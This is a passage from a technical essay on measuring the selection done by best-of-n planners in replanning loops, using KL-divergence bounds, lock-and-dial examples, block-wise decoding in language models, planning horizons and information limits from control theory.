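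If a narrow proposal is centred in the wrong place, the planner may never draw a good plan. Better targeting also doesn't always remove the growth in the number of samples needed. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) studied the related task of mapping which states a robot arm can reach. Targeted samples reduced the error faster than uniform ones, but with both methods the error fell more slowly as the number of dimensions rose from 4 to 8.

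The nominal count reflects none of these improvements, since it is 9 bits for 500 candidates whether the proposal is blind or excellent. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (2026) points out that the usual planners are also inefficient because they perturb the whole sequence at once and ignore its order in time. A planner that selects in stages can make many small choices instead of one very large one.

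## How do the bits add up over repeated replanning?

A replanning loop selects in stages. The apple agent's nominal counts add up to 126 bits over the 18 rounds of a full episode. To measure how far selection changes what the agent does, we need not this total but the KL divergence between the distribution of whole histories under the planner's loop and the distribution under the unselected baseline.

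### A ceiling on the total

A history lists every state and every executed action in order. Its probability is a product: the chance of the first action, the chance of the world's response to it, the chance of the next action given everything so far, and so on. The world responds to a given action in the same way in both loops, so when we divide one probability by the other, the factors for the world cancel and only the factors for the actions remain. The logarithm turns their product into a sum. Averaging over the histories that the planner's loop produces gives the chain rule:

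KL(history) = average of D₁ + average of D₂ + … + average of D_T

Here D_t compares the actions that the two loops would execute in round t if they had the same history up to that point. Each D_t comes from one best-of-n selection, so it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, and executing only the start of the chosen plan can only lower it. Therefore

KL(history) ≤ T · (ln n − (n − 1)/n) nats.

For the apple agent the ceiling is 18 × 5.57, or about 100 bits.

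We can check this with the robot that has an apple to its left. With two plans to choose from, it turns left with probability 3/4, which is worth 0.19 bits. If it faces the same choice twice, the four possible histories have probabilities 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16, compared with 1/4 each for the baseline. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.38 bits, exactly twice the figure for one round.

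The bits add up even if the rounds aren't independent. The planner's second choice can depend on the first in any way, because each D_t is conditioned on the history. However, both loops must draw from the same proposal distribution after the same history. If a planner builds its proposals around its previous plan, this holds only if the history includes that plan. If episodes vary in length, the average number of rounds replaces T. The 100 bits is an upper limit, because rounds with tied scores add less.

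Rank surprisals don't add up this way. A single unselected draw has an expected rank surprisal of 1.44 bits, so 18 rounds with n = 1 would total an expected 26 bits without any selection.

### One choice among n^T histories

Suppose a planner instead made a single choice among N complete histories. For its nominal count to match T rounds of best-of-n, it would need log₂ N = T · log₂ n, which means

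N = n^T.

For the apple agent, matching the nominal bit count with a single choice among whole histories would require sampling 128¹⁸, or about 8.5 × 10³⁷, histories. Matching the KL ceiling would require fewer, about 4 × 10³⁰, because the KL count is 1.4 bits below the nominal count in each of the 18 rounds, while a single large choice has that reduction only once. The replanning loop samples 18 × 128 = 2,304 plans.

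Balasundaram and Rameshwar analyse the same exponential for a single best-of-n choice among long sequences. To keep the divergence at δ nats per symbol as the sequence length m increases, n has to grow as e^(δm).

The derivation measures only how far replanning shifts the distribution of histories. Whether that shift is useful depends on what the score can detect along the way, so a planner with 2,304 imagined plans won't necessarily do as well as one that has searched 10³⁷ histories.

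### A lock with six dials

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Blind search must try fifty billion billion combinations on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 trials are enough.

A smaller lock makes the bits easy to follow. It has six dials with ten digits each, so there are a million combinations, and picking out the right one takes 19.9 bits. A planner sets the dials one at a time. For each dial it tries 22 random digits, with repeats allowed, and keeps one that clicks if it finds one. The chance that at least one of the 22 is right is

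1 − 0.9²² = 0.90,

and the chance that all six dials end up right is 0.90⁶, or 0.54. The planner has made 132 tries.

Now suppose that nothing clicks and the only signal is whether the lock opens. To reach the same 0.54, a planner that tries whole combinations at random needs about 770,000 of them. Between these two cases are locks that click only when a group of dials is right. The table gives the random tries needed for the same chance of opening:

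| When the lock clicks | Tries per group | Tries in all |
|---|---|---|
| After each dial | 22 | 132 |
| After each pair | 167 | 501 |
| After each set of three | 1,319 | 2,638 |
| Only when all six are right | 770,000 | 770,000 |

A planner that set one dial at a time on the silent lock would do even worse. For the first five dials, all 22 sampled digits score the same, so it chooses at random. It can see whether the lock opens only when it sets the last dial, and the other five are all right only once in 100,000 attempts. Its chance of success is nine in a million. The nominal count is 26.8 bits on both locks, because the planner makes six choices among 22 samples on each. The bits from separate choices combine to open the lock only when a partly right combination scores higher than a wrong one.

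Even on the clicking lock, n^T is too high. It gives 22⁶, or about 113 million combinations, but trying 770,000 random combinations gives the same chance of opening the lock as 22 tries per dial. A dial has only ten digits, so 22 tries contain many repeats, and keeping the best one shifts the dial's distribution by about 2.5 KL bits rather than the nominal 4.5. The total for six dials is 15.3 KL bits.

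The search through 770,000 whole combinations opens the lock just as often as the clicking search, but it amounts to only 9.7 KL bits. The clicking search's extra 5.6 bits come from how its failures end, so they don't matter to someone who cares only about whether the lock opens. When the clicking search fails, it still has five of the six dials right about three-quarters of the time, while a failed search of whole combinations ends no closer than chance.

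*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the lock result for programs that write text one symbol at a time. The program must produce a string of D zeros using a generator that emits 0 and 1 with equal chance. On average, this takes D · 2^D calls to the generator if only finished strings are checked, and 2D if the string is checked after every symbol. For 20 symbols, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40. The check used after each symbol is never wrong about whether the string so far can still be completed correctly.

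A better search algorithm can't always make up for a missing check. Botta and colleagues also construct a task in which the generator hides a string, and a guess reveals nothing about the string unless it matches exactly. Without a check on partial strings, every algorithm needs at least 2^(D−1) calls on average.

The score also has to arrive in time to guide the choice. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reward is the share of ones in a string of zeros and ones. A correct score would favour adding a 1 at every step. In the example, the score is delayed by one step, so it ignores the newest symbol. The two possible next symbols then always tie, and the output is as random as with no selection. The late score still shows whether the previous symbol was a good choice, and the paper's algorithm uses this by sometimes erasing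 symbols it has already written. A planner can likewise undo steps inside its model, but not steps that a robot has already taken.

### Choosing block by block

The closest published counterpart to this ceiling is in work on language models. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced a procedure that resembles a replanning loop. The model writes n candidate continuations of a fixed length, a second model scores them, and the best one is added to the answer. The process repeats from the longer text until the answer is complete. Because the second model has to score unfinished text, the researchers trained it to predict the reward that the finished answer will get.

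In an appendix, Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence of this procedure is at most

(expected number of blocks) · (ln n − (n − 1)/n) nats.

The proof splits off the first block, applies the single-choice bound to it, and repeats the argument on the remaining blocks. It makes no assumption about the quality of the scores. Beirami and colleagues explain that, much as in the lock example, choosing in blocks exponentially increases the effective n, the number of complete answers effectively compared, while the divergence grows only in proportion to the number of blocks.

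They also remark that the block procedure generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with an n ten times smaller, which is far from an exponential reduction. The remark goes back to an experiment in which Mudgal and colleagues rewarded a chatbot for writing longer replies. Six candidates per block achieved about the same length and divergence as 50 complete replies. They calculated both divergences from the upper-bound formulas, which give 4.2 bits for one choice among 50 and 1.4 bits for each choice among six. The two match at about three blocks, too few for an exponential difference to become large.

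Length is also easy to score halfway through an answer. The results were weaker for rewards that are harder to judge from a fragment. On helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summary quality, choosing block by block beat some of the training methods in the comparison but did not match choosing among complete answers. Shorter blocks generally did worse at the same divergence. A likely reason is that each choice then rests on less text, so more of the bits go to differences that don't matter in the finished answer.

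The additive bound grows large quickly. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it because there is no straightforward way to measure the actual divergence of block-by-block methods. The paper reports the following figures, converted here to bits, for blocks of 16 tokens (pieces of words). They correspond to about 15 blocks per answer.

| Candidates per block | Upper bound on the divergence (bits) | Reward on the worst-served objective |
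|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 13.6 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 26.1 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 40.0 | 1.27 |

A planner that chose once among complete answers would need about 3 × 10¹² answers to reach 40 KL bits. From the first row of the table to the last, the bound grows almost tenfold, but the reward does not quite double. This is partly the usual diminishing return on selection and may also be partly slack in the bound. The table alone can't separate the two.

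### Replanning against ranking whole plans

*Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports an older comparison that is closer to planning. It uses a simple puzzle, finding the list of integers with the largest sum. One method samples complete lists and ranks them. The other works like model predictive control, choosing the first number, fixing it, and moving on to the next. The step-by-step method needed fewer samples in every setting tested. With 1,000 samples, the success rate of ranking whole lists fell sharply as the problem grew. When the proposal distribution already favoured large numbers, both methods improved and the gap between them narrowed, as one would expect if selection adds less when the proposals are already good.

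Ma and colleagues also argue informally that, when both methods score the same number of complete plans, their step-by-step method is at least as likely as ranking whole plans to pick the right first action. When whole plans are ranked, the proposal distribution determines how often each first action is sampled, so a bad first action that is likely under that distribution gets many chances to appear in a plan that scores well by luck. The step-by-step method gives every first action the same number of completions.

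The puzzle is close to an ideal case for replanning because it has the same structure as the clicking lock. A larger number in any position raises the sum, whatever the other positions contain, and no later choice can undo that gain. The simulations therefore confirm that planning in stages saves samples when partial progress is visible and permanent, but they provide little evidence about tasks where progress is hidden or can be lost.

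### When the sum overstates the result

Even if every round's selection is real, its effects may not last. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, worked out the accounting for natural selection. They compare a population under selection with one that evolves without it, much as we compare a planner with its unselected baseline. The chain rule lets them split the divergence of a history in two ways, by going forwards or backwards through time. For two loops that begin in the same state, this gives

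sum over all rounds = divergence of the final state + average divergence of the routes to that state.

The second term on the right is never negative, so the sum is at least as large as the change in the final state.

A robot on a line shows how large the gap can be. The baseline steps left or right with equal probability. The planner draws enough candidates to get the preferred step almost every time, so each round adds 1 bit, for a total of 18 bits after 18 rounds.

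- If the planner always steps left, it ends 18 steps to the left. The baseline gets there once in 2¹⁸ episodes, so all 18 bits show up in the final position.
- If it alternates between left and right, it ends where it started. The baseline does that 18.5% of the time, so the final position accounts for only 2.4 bits. The other 15.6 bits single out one of the 48,620 routes that lead back to the start.

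In the second case, each choice undoes the one before. This can't happen with Simon's safe, because a dial that is set correctly never needs touching again. Suppose instead that the six-dial lock is loose, so that setting each new dial has an even chance of knocking the previous one to a random digit. The planner hears the same clicks and makes the same choices, so the sum is still 15.3 KL bits, but the chance that the lock opens falls from 54% to 2.8%.

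Later choices can also repeat what earlier ones have achieved. If the planner spent all six rounds on the first dial, spinning it afresh each time, the sum would again be 15.3 bits, but the final combination would differ from chance by only 2.5 bits. Hledík and colleagues draw a similar distinction between accumulating information and maintaining it. Selection may have to continue every generation just to stop mutation and chance from erasing what it has built up. Similarly, a planner that keeps a drone level in gusty wind makes new choices every second, but the drone ends up no more level than before.

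Whether the bits from repeated replanning are wasted depends on the goal. If a drone only has to be level when it lands, most of them don't affect the result. If it is filming and has to stay level throughout, every round contributes because the result is the whole flight.

*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects to the use of KL divergence in the evolutionary work because the divergence does not, in general, measure information as Shannon or Kolmogorov defined it, the two main modern definitions. It adds that calling the divergence a central quantity in information theory doesn't justify using it. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that selection has stored a certain number of bits in a genome. It doesn't affect the ceiling for a planner, which concerns only how much more likely selection makes some histories than others.

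## How much of the selection reaches the actions that are executed?

The KL ceiling on a replanning loop counts the full divergence of the chosen plan in every round, even when most of that plan is never executed. For example, a planner may pick a 16-step plan, execute one action and discard the other 15.

The *data-processing inequality* says that putting two distributions through the same operation can't increase the divergence between them. It is one of the basic properties collected by van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. Dropping everything after the first action is such an operation, so

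KL(first action) ≤ KL(whole plan).

A sharper limit holds when the planner draws the actions of a plan independently of one another. For that case, Hambardzumyan and Li (2020), in *Chang's lemma via Pinsker's inequality*, prove that the separate divergences add up to no more than the total:

KL(action 1) + KL(action 2) + … + KL(action H) ≤ KL(whole plan).

The proof applies the chain rule to the actions within a plan. When actions are proposed independently, conditioning on earlier actions never lowers the average divergence of a later one.

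If the score also treats all H actions alike, the terms on the left are equal, so the first action has at most 1/H of the plan's KL bits. The planner in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* keeps the best of 1,000 ten-step sequences and executes only the first action. This selection amounts to 8.5 KL bits, but under these two conditions at most 0.85 bits would reach the executed action.

### A sum of sixteen actions

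A simple task shows how much the loss matters. Each action is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution and added to a running total. The planner samples n = 100 plans at a time and aims for a large total after T = 16 steps. Its model is perfect and nothing unexpected happens, so any loss comes from the way it plans.

The score of an H-step plan is the sum of H independent numbers, so its standard deviation is √H. The best of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which makes its expected score 2.51·√H. The H actions contribute equally, so

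average first action = 2.51·√H / H = 2.51/√H.

With a one-step horizon the first action averages 2.51, and with a 16-step horizon it averages 0.63. Shifting a standard normal distribution by d costs d²/2 nats, so the first action's divergence is about

2.51²/(2H) nats = 4.54/H bits.

For H = 16, this is 0.28 bits, a little less than a sixteenth of the plan's 5.22. Selection also slightly narrows the distribution of the first action, which adds about a thousandth of a bit. Taken separately, the 16 actions account for 4.55 bits. The other 0.67 bits come from dependence between the actions. Winning plans' totals vary less than random plans' totals, so a low action in a winning plan tends to come with higher ones elsewhere.

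We can now compare four ways of using the planner. The unselected baseline adds up 16 random numbers, so its total has mean 0 and standard deviation 4. *Outcome bits* measure how unlikely the baseline would be to do at least as well. At the expected total, they are

outcome bits = −log₂ (1 − Φ(expected total / 4)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal number is below x. The expected totals are:

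- **One 16-step plan, executed in full:** 2.51 · √16 = 10.0
- **Replanning at every step with a constant 16-step horizon:** 16 · 2.51/√16 = 10.0
- **Replanning at every step up to the fixed end point:** 2.51 · (1/√16 + 1/√15 + … + 1/√1) = 16.7
- **Choosing one action at a time:** 16 · 2.51 = 40.1

| Method | Plans sampled | KL bits in executed actions | Outcome bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-step plan | 100 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
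| Constant 16-step horizon | 1,600 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Fixed end point | 1,600 | 16 | 16 |
| One action at a time | 1,600 | 83 | 77 |

All three replanning loops have a nominal count of 16 · log₂ 100 = 106 bits and a KL ceiling of 16 · 5.22 = 83 bits. Only the loop that chooses one action at a time reaches the ceiling.

The loop with a constant horizon does no better than a single choice, although it samples 16 times as many plans. It balances each action against 15 imagined successors, then discards them and draws new ones. Even at the sixteenth step it is still planning 15 steps past the deadline. (Its outcome bits exceed its KL bits because they also reward luck. An expected total of zero would score 1 bit, since the baseline gets at least that half the time.)

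When the planner plans only up to the deadline, its horizon shrinks at each step, so more of the selection reaches the actions that are executed. At the last step, it compares single actions and gets the full shift of 2.51. The last four steps provide 42% of the expected total. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* treats this *shrinking horizon* as a different problem from the usual *receding horizon*, which always extends the same distance ahead. The single-level planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) caps its horizon at the number of steps left, so its horizon also shrinks towards the end of a task.

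To reach an expected total of 40.1 with a single choice among 16-step plans, the planner would have to sample about 10²³ of them. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the same contrast for text in which every symbol adds to the reward. Most long sequences have close to the average reward per symbol, so the number of samples needed for a given gain per symbol grows exponentially with length. The paper also shows that sampling directly from the ideal distribution, if it were possible, would give the same trade-off between reward and divergence whether one chose symbol by symbol or in whole blocks. The inefficiency therefore comes from best-of-n sampling, not from looking far ahead.

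*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* provides some experimental support for choosing in small pieces. Picking among four candidates for each 16-token block earned a higher reward on the worst-served objective than picking among 16 whole responses of 256 tokens.

### What determines the first action's share

When scores and actions are normally distributed, selection among 100 plans shifts the first action by 2.51·ρ standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between the first action and the plan's score. The first action then carries about 4.5·ρ² bits. The 1/H share in the example is the special case in which each of the H actions accounts for 1/H of the variance of the score, so ρ² = 1/H.

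Discounting raises ρ. Suppose the planner keeps its constant 16-step horizon but gives each step's contribution 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The first action then accounts for 20% of the variance instead of 6%, about as much as with a five-step horizon and no discount. The expected total rises from 10.0 to 17.8, and the outcome bits rise from 7.4 to 18.

Correlated proposals can raise ρ even more. If every candidate plan repeated a single random number 16 times, the first action would determine the whole score, so all the selection would reach it and the loop would get 40.1 despite its long horizon. But such a planner can't consider plans that change course. A common compromise is *coloured noise*, which makes neighbouring actions similar but not identical. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) uses coloured noise to explore more widely,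 but the noise also increases the share of the selection that reaches the first action.

Hambardzumyan and Li's inequality can fail when proposals are dependent. They give a two-variable example in which the separate divergences sum to 1.02 nats and the joint divergence is 0.90 nats. The apple agent's turn-then-straight proposals are also strongly dependent. If the chosen plan turns for fewer than 50 steps, the 50 executed actions identify the whole plan. If the agent keeps only such plans, no KL bits are lost, even though it discards half of every plan.

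### When the reward comes late

Choosing one action at a time does better in the example because each action's effect is immediate. Either of two small changes to the task reverses the result. In one, an action affects the total only seven steps later. In the other, every unit gained is followed by a loss of two units three steps later, so a positive action lowers the total overall. The table gives the expected total for each version, including effects that arrive after the sixteenth step. The planner replans at every step with a constant horizon.

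| Horizon | Immediate effect | Effect seven steps later | Gain now, double cost three steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1 | 0 | −40.1 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 0 | 20.1 |
| 8 | 14.2 | 40.1 | 14.2 |
| 16 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 10.0 |

With the delayed effect, a horizon of seven steps or fewer is useless because every plan gets the same score. At eight steps, only the first action's effect arrives in time to affect the score, so all the selection falls on that action. At longer horizons, more actions affect the score, and the first action's share of the selection shrinks.

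Delayed penalties are worse for a short-sighted planner. With a one-step horizon, it selects for immediate gain and ends far below the unselected baseline. All 83 KL bits reach the executed actions, and they lower the total. The model predicts the next step perfectly, but the penalty comes after the planner's horizon.

The best horizon in these examples is therefore the shortest one that includes the important consequences of the first action. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* similarly warns that a short horizon can favor an action with a low immediate cost even when it leads to a difficult state. It suggests adding a terminal cost, an estimate of what happens after the horizon. In the delayed-cost example, a terminal cost of two units for every unit gained would let a one-step planner reach 40.1. But an arbitrary terminal cost can't replace a correct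 estimate.

*Soft MPCritic* (2026) learns such an estimate from experience. With an accurate model, shortening its 20-step horizon slowed learning, but the method still reached high performance with a five-step horizon after two million time steps. The paper also notes that a longer horizon needs more samples, so designers can't set the horizon and the number of samples independently.

Longer horizons were also not always better in experiments with other planners. *HaM-World* (2026) changed only the planning horizon of trained agents and found that the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9% to 86% worse than at the original six. In *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* (2026), two controllers had their lowest cost on a robot-arm task at five steps, the shortest horizon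 tested, but the best horizon varied with the task, controller and measure of success.

These results fit the example, but they don't isolate its mechanism. *HaM-World* attributes the decline to prediction errors that compound over a longer horizon, and both papers use planners that combine or refit many candidates instead of keeping the best one.

A planner can also keep a long horizon and select more often within it. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* extends all its candidate plans one knot at a time. When a few plans have most of the weight, it replaces low-weight plans with copies of high-weight ones before extending them further. This selects among early actions before the random effects of later actions can swamp theirs. In a navigation task with 28 knots per plan, this cut the collision rate by 30% compared with methods that score only complete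 plans. Selecting more often would help less with the delayed effect, where early scores carry no information about early actions.

### Executing several actions per plan

With a constant horizon and immediate effects, the expected total doesn't depend on how many actions the planner executes before replanning, because every action in the chosen plan has the same average, 2.51/√H. A planner with a 16-step horizon has an expected total of 10.0 over 16 steps whether it plans 16 times, four times or once, but its nominal count is 106, 27 or 6.6 bits respectively.

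A planner that executes its whole plan keeps all of the selection. Choosing a four-step plan and executing all of it, four times in a row, gives an expected total of 20.1, or 22 outcome bits. Replanning after every action with the same four-step horizon gives the same total but takes 1,600 samples instead of 400. The planner in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) executes its plans in full and repeats each of its five planned actions for five steps, so it covers 25 steps with five choices.

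When the planner plans up to a fixed end point, replanning less often does lower the expected total. Executing four actions at a time gives horizons of 16, 12, 8 and 4 steps and an expected total of 14.0, compared with 16.7 for replanning at every step. The outcome bits fall from 16 to 12.

### Keeping the rest of the old plan

So far, the planner has started from scratch in every round. It can instead keep the unexecuted part of its old plan as a candidate and replace it only if a new plan scores higher. If the end point is fixed and the model is perfect, the predicted total never falls from one round to the next.

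In the 16-step task, adding the remainder of the old plan to 100 fresh plans raises the expected total from 16.7 to about 18.7, and the outcome bits from 16 to about 19. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats the best scores as normally distributed. The gain is modest because the old plan was the best of only 100, and the best plan in a fresh batch is often just as good. But the count for a single round no longer describes the selection behind an executed action, since that action may have been kept through several rounds.

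The planner in *Towards Parallelizable Sampling-based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Bobiti and Lazar, 2017) makes better use of the old plan. It shifts the plan forward by one step, then tries new values for one action at a time, from the last action back to the first. It keeps a change only if the predicted cost falls. The computation grows only with the square of the horizon.

With 100 new values for each of 16 actions, this method would achieve the full average of 2.51 for the first action in the example. Because it compares values of one action while holding the others fixed, random differences in the later actions don't obscure the comparison. It would also work with delayed effects and penalties, because the 16-step horizon includes them. However, it would need 1,600 imagined plans per round instead of 100, and it depends on improvements that a single change can reveal, which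 almost never exist in the silent lock.

### Replanning frequency in practice

Experiments on how often to replan give mixed results. The driving agent in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* executed four actions per plan, and executing three gave similar results for most of the methods compared. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026), planning at every step improved success by about 20% on average over planning every five steps, though in most experiments planning less often did only slightly worse.

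In *LePlanner* (2026), replanning after each part of a five-part plan succeeded 52% of the time on a block-pushing task, compared with 88% for executing the whole plan. The paper ruled out six explanations, including chance and errors in the model, before changing the planner's objective.

*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) found a large effect in the opposite direction. Its controller solved an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. The paper cautions that its success measure counts a block that only passes through the target, which more frequent replanning could achieve by chance. Still, the 16-step example with a constant horizon predicts no difference between the two schedules. The model in that example is exact, so a new observation has no errors to correct.

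## What does feedback add that the sample count misses?

A planner that keeps the best of 100 sampled plans makes a 6.6-bit choice in every round, whether its camera is on or off. The chain-rule ceiling on the loop is also the same in both cases, because it is calculated by comparing actions, without accounting for the information the planner had when it chose them. But the planner can react to a gust of wind only if its camera is on. To capture this difference, we need to count the bits that pass from the state of the world into the action.

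The *entropy* of the state X, H(X), is the average number of bits needed to identify it. The *mutual information* between the state and the action A, I(X;A), is how much that entropy falls, on average, once we learn which action the controller chose. If the action doesn't depend on the state, the mutual information is zero.

### One bit in, one bit out

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published in 2000, proved a limit on what a controller can do with this information. They measure control by how much entropy it removes, since a regulator's job is to turn many possible states into a few. Their theorem is

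entropy removed ≤ B + I(X;A),

where B is the most entropy that any controller could remove without looking. Each observed bit therefore adds at most one bit to what blind control could achieve.

The simplest example has a state of one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The controller can leave the bit alone or flip it, so the result is the exclusive-or (XOR) of state and action. If the controller can't see the bit, the result is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever it does, so it can't reduce the entropy. If it can see the bit, it can leave a 0 alone and flip a 1, which makes the result always 0 and removes one bit of entropy for the one bit observed.

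The proof looks at one action at a time. Take all the occasions on which the controller chooses some action a. On those occasions, the state has a certain distribution, and the world responds just as it would to a blind controller that always chooses a and starts from that distribution. The entropy therefore falls by at most B. Averaging over the actions gives

H(X|A) − H(X′|A) ≤ B,

where X′ is the state afterwards and H(·|A) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the action. Not knowing the action can only increase uncertainty, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|A), and

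H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B = I(X;A) + B.

B is a maximum over all possible starting distributions, not just the one the controller faces. *Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the theorem, shows why this matters with a guessing game. The state is a string of five bits. If the controller guesses the string correctly, it becomes 00000, and otherwise the game replaces it with a random string other than 00000. Suppose the game starts with one of two equally likely strings. A controller that can tell them apart always guesses right and leaves no entropy, while a blind one is right half the time and leaves 3.5 bits. From this starting point, observing one bit therefore lowers the final entropy by 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds, because B is zero in this game and the controller that looks removes only the one bit of entropy present at the start.

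The limit can also be loose. In another version of the game, a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, and B is 1 bit. *Proof Explained* considers a controller that reads four of the five bits and guesses that the last is 1. Starting from 32 equally likely strings, the controller removes 2.17 bits of entropy. From this result alone, someone could conclude only that it used at least 1.17 bits of information, although it used 4.

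### How n limits what gets through

Suppose a best-of-n planner plays the XOR game and reads the bit without error. It proposes "leave" and "flip" with equal probability, so its odds are the same as in the earlier choice between turning left and right. With two candidates, it chooses correctly three times in four, the mutual information is 0.19 bits, and the planner removes 0.19 bits of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, analyzed the same game for a controller whose sensor sometimes misreads the bit. The planner with two samples does exactly as well as a controller that always picks the right action for its reading but misreads the bit one time in four.

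A similar limit applies to any planner that draws from the same proposal distribution Q in every state. Let P_x be the distribution of the plan it keeps in state x, and let P̄ be the average of P_x over all states. The ratio P_x/Q is the product of P_x/P̄ and P̄/Q, so taking logarithms and averaging gives

average of D(P_x‖Q) = I(X;A) + D(P̄‖Q).

The left side is the average KL count for one best-of-n choice, which is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. The last term is never negative. Therefore

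I(X;A) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

For n = 100, a planner can pass at most 5.2 bits per round into its plan, however good its camera and model are. The apple agent draws from the same turn-then-straight plans in every round, so its limit is 5.6 bits per round.

The equation also splits the KL bits into a part that depends on the state and a part that is the same in every state. Suppose the apple is on the left in three rounds out of four, and the planner samples enough plans to turn towards it every time. If it proposes left and right equally often, each choice amounts to 1 KL bit. Of this, 0.81 bits depend on where the apple is. The other 0.19 bits reflect a general preference for the left, which the planner could have with its camera off.

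In an example from Bania (2019), *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, the state is a normally distributed error and the controller adds a correction to it. If the action carries I bits about the error, the average squared error can't fall below 4^(−I) times its original value, so each bit at best halves the typical error. Together with the limit on I(X;A), this means a best-of-n planner with fixed proposals can reduce the typical error by a factor of at most about n/e, which is 37 for 100 samples. If the planner draws its corrections from the most suitable normal distribution and keeps the one that leaves the smallest error, the factor is about n/4 when n is large.

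### Proposals that depend on the state

The limit no longer applies if the proposals depend on the current state. In the XOR game, a trained policy that observes the bit and always proposes the right action passes a full bit from state to action with n = 1, without any selection. The scoring step still adds at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats of divergence, but this is measured from a proposal distribution that already depends on the state. A planner can therefore make heavy use of its observations even when n is small.

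A planner can remember its own past choices with its camera off, so its proposals can depend on them without breaking the limit. Touchette and Lloyd give a version of their theorem for this case, which counts only the information that each action carries beyond the history of earlier actions. The derivation above also works once we condition on that history. As with the KL ceiling, the history must include the previous plan if the planner builds its proposals around that plan.

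### The smallest workable sample count

Some tasks require a minimum flow of information from state to action. Suppose that the distance x from a target multiplies by a at every step unless the controller intervenes:

next x = a·x − action + disturbance.

If the controller knows only that x lies in an interval of width L, one step stretches that interval to width a·L. With M possible actions, the controller can divide the interval into M pieces and choose a different correction for each, which leaves a width of at least a·L/M. After T steps, the controller has chosen among M^T sequences of actions, and the width is at least L·(a/M)^T. To keep the width from growing, M must be at least a, so the controller needs at least log₂ a bits per step. Disturbances add new uncertainty at every step, so in practice it needs slightly more.

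This is the *data-rate theorem* of control. A system with several dimensions stretches or shrinks by a different factor in each of its natural directions, and these factors are the sizes |λ| of its *eigenvalues*. The controller needs more bits per step than the sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable eigenvalues, those with |λ| above 1. Directions that shrink by themselves require no bits. For example, a system with factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.8 needs more than 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step.

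*Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) covers systems with random disturbances. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits other general versions to Tatikonda and Mitter. According to the 2019 paper, keeping a system near a point, keeping it inside a region, and making it stable from any starting state all lead to the same sum if the system is linear, but are fundamentally different problems if it is nonlinear.

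Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, found the minimum number of distinct messages needed to stabilize a system when the controller learns about the state only through one message per step. The minimum is *a* rounded down, plus one, so a single bit per step is enough when *a* is at least 1 but less than 2. If disturbances never exceed *b*, the controller can keep a bound *C* on how far *x* is from the target, learn only whether *x* is positive or negative, and push back by *a*·*C*/2. The new bound is *a*·*C*/2 + *b*, which settles at 4 when *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.

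A best-of-n planner does not receive a reliable message. Its random proposals act like a noisy channel from the state to the action. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization of a linear system* shows that the capacity of a noisy channel, the most information it can carry per use, must also be at least log₂ a. For a planner whose proposals don't depend on the current state, the capacity is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, so it needs

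ln n − (n − 1)/n ≥ ln a.

The table compares the smallest n that meets this condition with the number of messages that Kostina and colleagues found.

| Growth per step (a) | Bits needed | Reliable messages | Minimum samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 11 | 27 |

When the growth factor a is large, the planner needs at least e·a samples, or about 2.7a. The extra factor of e corresponds to the 1.44 bits by which the KL count falls short of the nominal count.

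These numbers depend on how often the planner acts. If a deviation doubles every second, the controller needs 1 bit per second. At ten plans per second, the deviation grows by a factor of only 1.07 between plans, and two candidates provide more than the 0.1 bits needed. If the planner executes each plan for two seconds without new observations, the deviation quadruples between plans, and it needs at least ten candidates.

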